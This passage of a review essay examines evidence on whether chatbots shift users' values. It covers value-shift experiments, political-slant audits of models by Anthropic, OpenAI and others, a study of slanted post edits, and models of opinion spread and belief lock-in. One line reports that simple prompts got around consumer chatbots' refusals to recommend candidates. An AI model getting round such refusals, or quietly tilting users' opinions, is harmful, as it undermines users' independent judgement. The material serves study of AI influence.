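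One measure of variety did fall by the third task. People who had talked with a model differed less from each other in how strongly they favoured some values over others, although not in which values they favoured. This appeared after the average shift had mostly gone, so researchers who looked only at averages could easily miss it. Part of the contrast again arose because the control group had become more varied.

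Participants rated all three models favourably, but those who liked or trusted a model more were not detectably more likely to shift. Low trust in a chatbot may therefore not protect a user from its influence, although a sample of 150 could easily miss a modest relationship.

### How long a shift has to last

A sceptic could accept all these results but say they concern moods more than values. Psychologists generally think that a person's overall ranking of values changes slowly, over years. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's value priorities shifted, meaning the relative weight they gave to different values while making a particular judgement. If those weights return to normal by the next task, it's misleading to say that people have taken on a model's values.

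But even a temporary shift can have a permanent result if someone makes a decision while it lasts. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer in another city may accept it that evening. If the conversation briefly made achievement seem more important than her relationship, she still has to live in the new city after her priorities return to normal. People tend to consult chatbots when they are deciding something, so the timing in the experiment is less reassuring than it looks.

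How serious this worry is depends on whether a shift of less than half a point on a questionnaire can change a real choice. It might do so only for people who were nearly undecided. The participants were also advising strangers. Someone thinking about her own partner may be harder to influence, or she may talk to the model for longer and reveal more, which could increase its effect.

The effects lasted two weeks in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where the models had instructions to persuade, and less than an hour in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where they didn't. The instructions may not explain this difference, because the experiments also used dilemmas differently. Lyu and colleagues' participants discussed 20 dilemmas and later answered questions about the same ones, while Rahman and colleagues' participants discussed one dilemma and then moved to a new one. Lyu and colleagues might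 have found a smaller effect after two weeks if they had used new dilemmas.

Research on other attempts to change values doesn't settle the question either. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that found small to medium effects on people's value priorities. One 30-minute exercise had effects that researchers could still detect four weeks later. But those exercises were designed to change values, for example by asking people to give reasons for their values. Teng and colleagues cite a finding that when people conform to others' opinions, the change lasts no more than three days.

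The best test of the structural claim would randomly assign half the participants to use an ordinary assistant for several months and ask the other half to go without, then measure everyone's values with questions unrelated to anything they had discussed with the assistant. Researchers would struggle to keep the second group away from AI, and many people would drop out. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence that ordinary use changes people's values beyond a single session remains thin, and no one yet knows whether repeated short shifts add up over years.

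### Habits that outlast the system

There is firmer evidence that people can keep repeating an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Some participants also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI, which was right for most samples but always wrong for one type, where 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

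In an experiment with 199 people, participants who saw an AI's recommendations misclassified 35% of samples of the type that the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. When the recommendations stopped, the first group still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for the others. The first group also carried the error over to five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was correct. They chose the answer that matched the AI's error 2.9 times on average, compared with 2.2 times for people who had never seen its advice.

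A further experiment tested whether practicing alone first would protect people. Participants who did so made errors on 7% of the misleading samples, but this rose to 37% once they received the AI's recommendations. Those who started with the recommendations and then worked without them hardly improved, from 37% to 33%. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully at the samples and needed time to start again, or they may have learnt a wrong rule from the AI. The last experiment fits the second explanation somewhat better, because errors did not fall significantly during the 40 samples people classified after the recommendations stopped.

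These results are more worrying than they seem in one respect, because participants copied the AI even though they could check its answer by looking at the picture, and contested questions often offer nothing comparable to check. The samples with equal numbers of cells are the closest to such questions, and the AI's error spread to those. The results are less worrying in another respect, because people had no previous beliefs about the invented disease and the whole experiment took place in one session. Changing someone's view of what they owe their family is much harder than giving them a wrong rule about coloured dots.

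Newer work suggests that people can also take on an AI system's apparent confidence. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later decided alone. This could matter for values even if people's opinions stay the same. A voter who becomes very sure of an existing view after talking to a confident chatbot may be less willing to reconsider it.

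### Pupils and textbooks

A lasting effect seems most likely in education, because pupils are still forming their views and may use the same system for years. No controlled study appears to have tested whether AI tutors change pupils' values, and the closest comparison comes from textbooks.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a reform of Chinese school textbooks that provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. The staggered timing let the researchers compare students of similar ages who had studied the old and new versions. Students who had studied the new curriculum had more positive views of how China is governed, different views of democracy, and more doubts about free markets. These were often the changes the government had intended. The evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed.

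This is evidence that teaching materials can change people's political outlook. The students were at university when the researchers surveyed them, so the effects had lasted beyond the lessons. But the government chose the content deliberately, and pupils across a province had to study it, whereas an AI tutor's slant may be accidental and may differ from one pupil's conversation to the next. Pupils also hear from teachers, who can disagree with the tutor.

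Researchers could test AI tutors more directly by randomly assigning classes to tutors that give the same facts about a famine in a different order, starting with either the failed harvest or the grain exports. Months later, they could ask the pupils who was to blame for a different famine that the tutor had never mentioned. If the two groups gave different answers, the pupils would have learnt something from the order of the facts and applied it to a new case, which is much closer to taking on a value than remembering what a tutor told them.

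## Can a model's slant be brought to zero?

If developers could remove a model's slant completely, it would matter much less how readily people absorb values from it. But a model can do well on one test of slant and badly on another. Researchers may ask the model for its opinion, compare its replies to matching requests from opposite sides of a dispute, or have it edit people's writing and see how the edits change the opinion expressed.

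### Asking for an opinion

The most direct test is to ask a model which side it favours, as Rystrøm did with Delphi. During the 2026 US midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%.

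Those percentages measure how consistently each model chose a party, but not how strongly it preferred that party. A model that rated one party's candidates very slightly higher in every race would choose that party 100% of the time, because the question gives it no way to indicate that its preference is slight.

Ordinary users would also have seen different responses, because Convovo sent its questions through the API, which developers use to build a model into their own products. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose when the researchers asked them the same question, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh said that simple prompts could get around the refusals, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. He also found that before answering, ChatGPT searched more often for candidates'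 positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. That difference could slant even an answer that names no candidate.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test by Princeton researchers of ChatGPT as people use it. In the last days before the election, 160 people in five states with close Senate races sent the same questions from their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and they think the lean came from what the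 answers emphasised.

This effect is very small and comes from a preliminary analysis in which two language models rated the answers. But an auditor could easily miss even a much larger effect of this kind, because the answers given to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. The average over all users could be zero while people on both sides got answers tilted towards what they already believed.

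The researchers repeated the test about a week after the election with 167 people, who now asked whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. The change to the past tense may explain part of the rise. ChatGPT had also stopped citing the official source of voting information, which it cited in 78% of such answers before the election. Whatever the cause, the near-zero score from the start of November no longer described ChatGPT two weeks later.

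### Matching requests from opposite sides

Developers mostly test their models for slant by comparing replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from the left and one from the right. For example, both might ask for persuasive essays about the parties' healthcare policies. A second language model then judges whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would get a low score if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

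Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 only 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its replies. Grok 4 and Llama 4 did so at similar rates, 34% and 31%, despite their very different scores for even-handedness.

An even-handedness score doesn't measure which side a model favours. A model that treats 34% of pairs unevenly has no slant on average if it favours the left in half of those pairs and the right in the other half. Another model might treat only 2% of pairs unevenly but favour the same party every time, which gives it a small slant despite its much better score. Llama 4's result shows that the model often treated the two sides differently, and users on either side could reasonably complain about that, but we can't tell from the result whether the differences added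 up to a lean.

The comparison between companies is also a bit rough. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. One of Anthropic's own models graded the responses, although GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs they both judged. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so a score partly reflects the grader's judgement.

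According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Grading such a pair requires deciding whether not answering is neutral, which people have long disputed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. This is some of the best evidence for the view that engineers can remove slant, because the company could find where its model fell short and the next version did better there.

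The latest figure is harder to assess. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed 99% for three newer models in October. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, so its reporting needs checking. It says it could not find how many pairs Anthropic used or identify the grader. In the site's own test, an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, since a model that fails 8% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 36 pairs (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05).

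OpenAI's test varies how heated the question is as well as which side it comes from. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On immigration, they range from a complaint about "racist border militarization", through a neutral question about the border's role in security, to a claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

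- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The company says GPT-5's scores are about 30% lower. The models did well on calm questions and worse on heated ones, and heated liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than heated conservative ones did.

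OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even these do not score zero. Perhaps the rubric is too strict, or perhaps a determined critic could find fault with any answer. Either way, zero isn't a practical target on this scale, and OpenAI can only measure how far a model is from the best answers its staff could write. The score also counts faults in either direction, so opposite errors add up, whereas they would cancel out in a measure of average lean.

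OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, where Parikh saw the models looking up different issues.

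### What happens to an edited post

All the tests above start with a request about politics. Someone who asks a model to polish a post has already decided what to say, so her own draft is the obvious reference point for measuring the model's slant. This makes the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues the cleanest measurement so far.

The study used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models had to improve posts from Twitter and turn single-sentence arguments from the internet into posts. In every case, they were instructed to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

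To score the opinion in each text, the researchers then built five classifiers per topic. Each classifier compares a text with the average of human-written texts in favour and the average of those against, and returns a value between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The combined score gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers. On human-written texts, the combined classifiers identified the right side about 87% of the time for the Twitter posts and 90% for the arguments. As before, the bias of an edit is y − x, the edited version's score minus the original's.

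Although the models were instructed to preserve the meaning of the Twitter posts, their edits moved the average bias in one direction for nearly every pair of model and topic. The few exceptions were not statistically significant. Making every post more forceful would not explain this shift, because the sample was balanced between posts for and against, as far as the available posts allowed, so the changes would roughly cancel out.

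The main analysis leaves out edits that landed on the opposite side from the original, since few users would publish them. But these reversals happened quite often with some models. For the Twitter posts, the percentages were:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
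| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Some reversals look like misreadings, which don't necessarily show a slant. One person wrote sarcastically that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral's improved version dropped the sarcasm and ended with "#ClimateAction". But misreadings alone would be unlikely to go so overwhelmingly in one direction on feminism.

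Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant is not simply left-wing either. Part of it may be a tendency towards enthusiasm, as in the cheerful replies that Gmail suggested. This could also explain why the same model shifted posts against atheism, because many posts opposing atheism are devout and an upbeat edit of a post about religion can easily sound like faith. When one sceptic wrote that the crucifixion had started only the Dark Ages, Ministral's version called it "the cornerstone of hope for billions". Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a developer who corrected only for party politics would leave the enthusiasm in place.

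The classifiers may confuse a positive tone with support, and the researchers say that human readers should check the results. They did run one check, adding a sentence to Gemma's instructions that ranged in steps from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones. The measured biases moved in the expected directions. On abortion, the shift in favour weakened and then reversed as the added sentence became more conservative.

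If a bias on one topic can change from positive to negative, a developer should be able to find a setting in between where it is close to zero. However, the same conservative sentence also moved posts about Trump upwards, and Gemma's edits already favoured him. A developer would need a separate correction for each topic, and people could always raise a topic that nobody had tested.

### Stated opinions and editing

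Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that". The opinions in these statements correlated moderately with the bias in the edits (r = .41), so a model that wrote favourably about a topic tended to shift other people's posts in the same direction.

Differences in stated opinion account for only about 17% of the differences in editing bias (the square of the correlation). An auditor who only asks models for their opinions will therefore miss most of the bias in how they edit. On atheism, the auditor would also get the direction wrong, because the models expressed a positive opinion of it but tended to shift posts against it.

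GPT-5.6 Luna changed people's posts much less than Gemma did. Its reversals on feminism were still lopsided, but it made less than a third as many. Better models may reduce that number further, and a narrower task would too. A tool that only corrected spelling would have little opportunity to change anybody's opinion, but it would also do less of what people want when they click "Improve my post".

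### One sentence in Grok's prompt

Grok 4's score of 96% would reassure someone choosing a model, including a federal agency buying one under Executive Order 14319. But a later version of Grok leaned clearly towards one side when used for X's "Explain this post" feature. Both results can be accurate because the tests used different versions and different prompts. A company therefore can't test a model once and assume that every product built on it will behave the same way.

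X's Grok feature returns three bullet points about a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 claims. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it, whereas most claims about pro-life posts supported them and only 4% opposed them.

They define the support bias as

P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

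where P is the probability of getting that kind of claim for that kind of post. A value of zero would mean that Grok backs both sides' posts equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A matching measure of how often Grok contradicts each side gave a much smaller bias of 0.04, also in the pro-life direction.

Most of this lean came from the guideline "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is online slang for holding to an opinion without caring who disapproves.) Adding this line to the other three guidelines in X's prompt raised the support bias by an estimated 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28). It produced more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. No other guideline significantly increased both biases. The first guideline, to provide relevant context, increased the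 neutral claims, while the fourth, to provide scientific evidence, reduced them.

This case gives considerable support to the view that slant can be removed, because the lean had an identifiable cause and X could delete the sentence at any time. Outsiders found the sentence because X publishes the prompt. But X can also add sentences, and this one added about 20 percentage points to Grok's lean. The sentence includes the instruction to "remain objective", so a company can't rely on such an instruction to make its product neutral.

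Neither bias was statistically significant without the line, but either could still be nonzero. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.24 leaves a support bias of roughly 0.04. If this estimate is about as uncertain as the original, which was uncertain by about 0.15 in each direction, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.19. Without the line, Grok might have no lean, or it might keep most of its original one.

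To show that a slant is negligible, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a slant they would ignore, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. If they chose 0.05, they would need to reduce the uncertainty from 0.15 to less than 0.05. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so this would take more than nine times as many posts, or over 700. Running Grok more often on the same 78 posts would help much less, because those posts may be unusual. They all date from 2016, and the pro-life ones may happen to contain claims that are easier to support.

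### Zero compared with whose middle?

Developers can also ask readers whether a model seems slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because Democrats perceived it too, partisanship is a less obvious explanation. The study also found that people could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But a reader's impression depends on where she thinks the middle is, and Americans of both parties may place it differently from people in other countries.

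Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study that used a different midpoint, based on the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Researchers compared those positions with the stances in just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

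The same model could easily be left-wing in one country and centrist in another, though the American and Swedish studies don't show this, because they used different methods and took place more than a year apart. Suppose that on a 100-point scale of support for public spending, the midpoint between the American parties is 50 and the midpoint between the Swedish parties is 60. A model whose answers average 60 has no slant by the Swedish standard and a slant of 10 by the American one. If its answers average 55, it has a slant of 5 by each. A company could have the model answer differently in each country, but then the model would fail any test that requires the same answer for everyone.

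No model can be at zero on every measure, because some measures contradict each other. But many are compatible. For example, a model can decline to pick candidates, write equally good essays for both parties and leave the opinion in someone's draft alone, and a developer could get close to zero on all three at once. Each measure needs its own test, though, and a new test whenever the prompt, the product or the political debate changes. A developer can realistically claim only that the slant on certain topics, in a certain product and against a stated reference point, is smaller than some margin. How small that margin has to be depends on how many people use the product, and on whether a shift of a few points stays with each user or spreads to the people they talk to.

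## Do small shifts add up across a society?

A shift too small to notice in one conversation could still matter if it builds up over the years or spreads from users to the people around them. To illustrate the build-up, Reiser asks readers to imagine an AI model that changes how a company's employees think by 0.04% a day, which he says compounds to 100% over four years.

### A drift of 0.04% a day

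A change of 0.04% a day compounds to about 79% over four years, or about 1,460 days (1.0004^1,460 ≈ 1.79). Reaching 100% would take about nine months longer.

Compounding is also a poor description of how opinions change. Money in a bank compounds because the interest earns interest, but an employee who has moved towards an AI system's view has no obvious reason to move further tomorrow than she did today, and on a scale from 0 to 100 she eventually reaches the end. She moves 58 points in four years if she moves 0.04 points every day, but covers only 44% of the original distance if she moves 0.04% of the remaining distance every day.

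All of these would be huge changes, and all of them assume that she never loses any of the shift. Suppose instead that each day's shift fades, so that half of it has gone after h days. The total stops growing when a day's fading cancels the day's new shift. If d is the daily shift, this happens at

total = d / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

With d = 0.04 points, the totals are:

| Half of each shift has gone after | Total after four years | Level the total approaches |
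|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.08 points | 0.08 points |
| 2 weeks | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 months | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1 year | 20 points | 21 points |
| Never | 58 points | The end of the scale |

How far the employee ends up from where she began depends on how long each shift lasts. The same daily drift could move her less than a point or more than halfway across the scale. The effects that Lyu and colleagues measured shrank by a quarter to two-fifths in two weeks. If her shifts faded at that rate, her total movement would be limited to one or two points.

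The steady half-life is also an assumption. Most of each shift might disappear quickly while a little stays for good. If 5% of each shift were permanent and the rest had a half-life of two weeks, the total after four years would be 3.7 points, and it would keep growing by about 0.7 points a year. An experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss that 5%.

Reiser's rate is invented, and a rate of 0.004% would make every total in the table a tenth as large. His totals also hold only if the drift goes in the same direction every day, which is plausible for a model with a consistent slant on one topic but less plausible for a person's whole outlook.

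### How an edit could spread through a network

People also influence each other, so a slanted edit could affect readers who then repeat the opinion to others. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this by adding an AI system to a standard model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. The model works in rounds:

1. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour).
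2. Everyone writes a message that expresses their current opinion, x. The AI system edits it, so that readers perceive the opinion y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν.
3. Each person averages the opinions that she perceives in her neighbours' messages, giving more weight to the neighbours who influence her most.
4. Her new opinion is λ times her starting opinion plus (1 − λ) times that average. Then everyone writes again.

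Here ν is the AI system's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. m is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit, so a smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν. λ is a person's stubbornness, the weight she keeps on the opinion she started with. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose opinion never changes.

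Suppose that m = 0.9, ν = 0.7, λ = 0.3 and the average starting opinion is 0.45. The AI system's one-off bias is the average change it makes to people's starting opinions, which is (1 − m)(ν − 0.45) = 0.025. In the first round, people perceive an average opinion of 0.475. They give this a weight of 70%, so their own average rises by 0.0175. In the next round, the system edits messages that are already slightly more favourable, and the average rises by another 0.011. Each rise is 63% as large as the last, because m(1 − λ) = 0.63. The rises add up to 0.047.

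The final change in the average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 1.89 in this example. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. With λ = 0.6, the factor falls to 0.625 and the final change is only 0.016, less than the one-off bias. So whether conversation amplifies a slant or dampens it depends on how stubborn people are. When m = 0.9, it amplifies the slant only if λ is below about 0.47.

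Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks, mainly a sample of Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with the changes that Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts. In the simulations, the model edited every message from a fixed share of users, and the others wrote for themselves.

In the abortion simulation, 40% of users started in favour and 60% against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without the AI system, the average opinion stayed against abortion. As more users adopted the system, the average became more favourable, matching the direction of Gemma's edits. The effect was strongest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the edits favoured the smaller side. When 60% of users adopted the system, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias.

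The factor of 8.9 is the most extreme result across many simulation settings, and a large multiple of a tiny bias can still be a small shift. In the linear formula, the factor can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ = 0.3. Reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning people gave what they read at least nine times as much weight as their initial view. The simulations were not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

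### How far to trust the model

The original model has done well in experiments with people and in comparisons with real data. Nobody has run these tests on the version with an AI system in the middle, and its results depend on several assumptions.

Stubbornness (λ) matters most. Many people have held the same view on abortion for decades, so a λ of 0.3 seems low for them. That value may be more realistic for opinions on school uniforms or a new local tax. The network could therefore amplify a slant on topics that people have barely thought about and dampen it on the topics that divide them most.

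The model also assumes that adopters publish every edit and that readers take every message at face value. But some users would reject an edit that exaggerated their view, and some readers discount posts that sound as if a chatbot wrote them. The model also leaves out news events and traditional media, which could easily move opinion more than an editing tool does. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that people's adoption of edits, outside events and other media need study.

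The model is too reassuring, however, because it includes only an edit's effect on readers' opinions. The writer may also come to believe the stronger, edited version that she has published under her own name.

The starting opinions are also fixed, so the change is reversible. If the platform switched the editing off, people would return to their starting opinions, and the average in the worked example would fall from 0.497 back to 0.45. But children have no fixed opinions from before the system existed. Suppose each generation starts with the average opinion at which the previous one finished. In the same example, every generation would then close about 19% of the remaining gap to the AI system's neutral point of 0.7, and the average would gradually approach that point even if no individual were ever easy to persuade.

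### People who never use the system

If the network model is right, refusing to use an AI system may protect a person very little. If only 60% of people in the worked example use the editing tool, and 60% of each person's neighbours are users, the average opinion rises by 0.031 instead of 0.047. Non-users' opinions shift as much as users' do, because in this model people change their minds only by reading what others have written.

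Users probably change more than non-users, since they also talk to the system directly. But some experimental evidence suggests that people can pick up a bias just by seeing an AI system's output. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants viewed these images three at a time, for 1.5 seconds per set. Before and after viewing them, participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager.

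Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Although the images appeared only briefly, they matter for this question because people scroll past many such pictures without asking an AI system for anything. However, participants knew that the images were supposed to show financial managers, and they answered questions about financial managers straight afterwards. They may have treated the images as information about who does the job, rather than changing their view of who should do it.

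### Training on what people have already absorbed

So far, we have assumed that the AI system's slant stays the same. But developers train new models on newer text and ratings, some of which come from people who have used the old models. Reiser describes this as a loop in which AI shapes users, users create content, and that content trains the next AI.

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose that after each round of training, the neutral point in the worked example rises by exactly as much as public opinion has risen. The first model raises the average opinion by 0.047 and its successors raise it further, but the total levels off at 0.058 because some people are stubborn. For the total to be much larger, new models would have to exaggerate what they learn from people, or people would have to become more willing to change their minds.

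Glickman and Sharot found that an AI system can exaggerate in this way. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

The system amplified people's bias because their answers were inconsistent. If a system can't predict someone's answer from the picture, it can improve its score by guessing the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training the system on two other sets of labels, each with the same three-point bias. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the system's bias was also three points. When the labels were random, it called every array "more sad". This should worry anyone who trains a system on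 judgements of contested questions, because people disagree about these more than about faces.

New participants then judged 300 arrays, and saw the system's answer to each one after giving their own. Working alone beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. Their initial answers gradually moved towards the system's bias, reaching 61% "more sad" in the last block. They weren't copying, because they hadn't yet seen the system's answer for that array.

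Other groups went through the same steps with people in place of the AI system. The bias did not grow, partly because the people giving advice were less biased than the system and partly because participants paid less attention to them. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI system disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when a person did. When the researchers told participants that the AI system was a person, its influence weakened but did not disappear.

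Glickman and Sharot's experiment covered only one pass through the loop. They did not train a second system on the answers of people whom the first had influenced, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing or level off. We also don't know how long the bias lasts. Participants working alone tended to lose their initial bias after the first block of trials, and they might have lost this one too.

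The same process can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they again answered before seeing its estimate. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. We can check the algorithms by counting dots, but we have no similar way to check a chatbot's view of how much citizens owe each other.

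### Confidence that feeds on itself

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a loop of this kind could lock in a society's beliefs. Their explanation depends on people becoming too confident.

Suppose someone estimates that a new factory will bring 200 jobs to her town. She tells a chatbot, and its developer later trains it on conversations like hers. When she then asks the chatbot for an estimate, it gives a number close to 200. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, although the number is partly based on her own guess. Her greater confidence then goes into the next round of training.

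In the mathematical model, n users repeatedly make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. The AI system gives each user's belief a weight of s, and each user gives the system's belief a weight of u. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The result depends on the product n·s·u, which is how much the repeated confidence grows on each trip from the users to the system and back.

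The users' estimates eventually reach the truth if n·s·u is at most 1, but settle on a false value if it is greater than 1. Above 1, confidence from repetition grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so the new evidence soon has almost no effect. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the model 15 times with a product of 0.9, the estimates moved towards the truth. With a product of 1.1, they settled on a false value every time.

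The threshold looks low, and it falls as the number of users grows. With 100 users, the weights s and u need to be only just above 0.1, and with a million, only slightly above 0.001. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each voice less as a group gets larger, so large populations don't automatically meet the condition.

"False" here describes any estimate that isn't exactly right. If many people measure something independently and without a shared bias, their early average will usually be close to the truth, so they may lock in an estimate that is only slightly wrong. Lock-in is more dangerous if they begin with the same mistake. On questions of value, such as whether equality matters more than freedom, there may be no true quantity to measure. The mathematics can still illustrate how people become sure of a view by hearing it repeated, but it can't establish that the view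 is wrong.

Lock-in is inevitable in the model because users never notice the double counting and nothing else informs them or the AI system. Qiu and colleagues recognise that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human data, could work against lock-in. They consider it an open question which forces are stronger.

### Simulated citizens and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues used the small model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and see how this might work in ordinary language. Each simulated person held a belief about one of four topics, including population decline and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. The beliefs were based on posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In every round, the simulated people consulted a supposed expert, played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their beliefs.

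On all four topics, the simulated people's views became less varied and ended near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

If the expert had only passed on the average of the group's own beliefs, an evenly divided group would have stayed in the middle. The movement to 0.9 probably came from how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises or reacts to arguments, and the researchers note that one pattern they saw, a tendency to hedge, varied between models. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how language models behave when they talk to each other than of how people would. Real people also have jobs, friends and memories that a prompt of a few lines leaves out.

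Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in the WildChat data, about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts from the messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured the diversity of the concepts in people's messages as

D = 1 − log(average of T / T_uv) / log T

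T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and T_uv is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. D is 1 if the pairs have nothing in common, because the smallest branch is then the whole tree, and 0 if every concept is identical.

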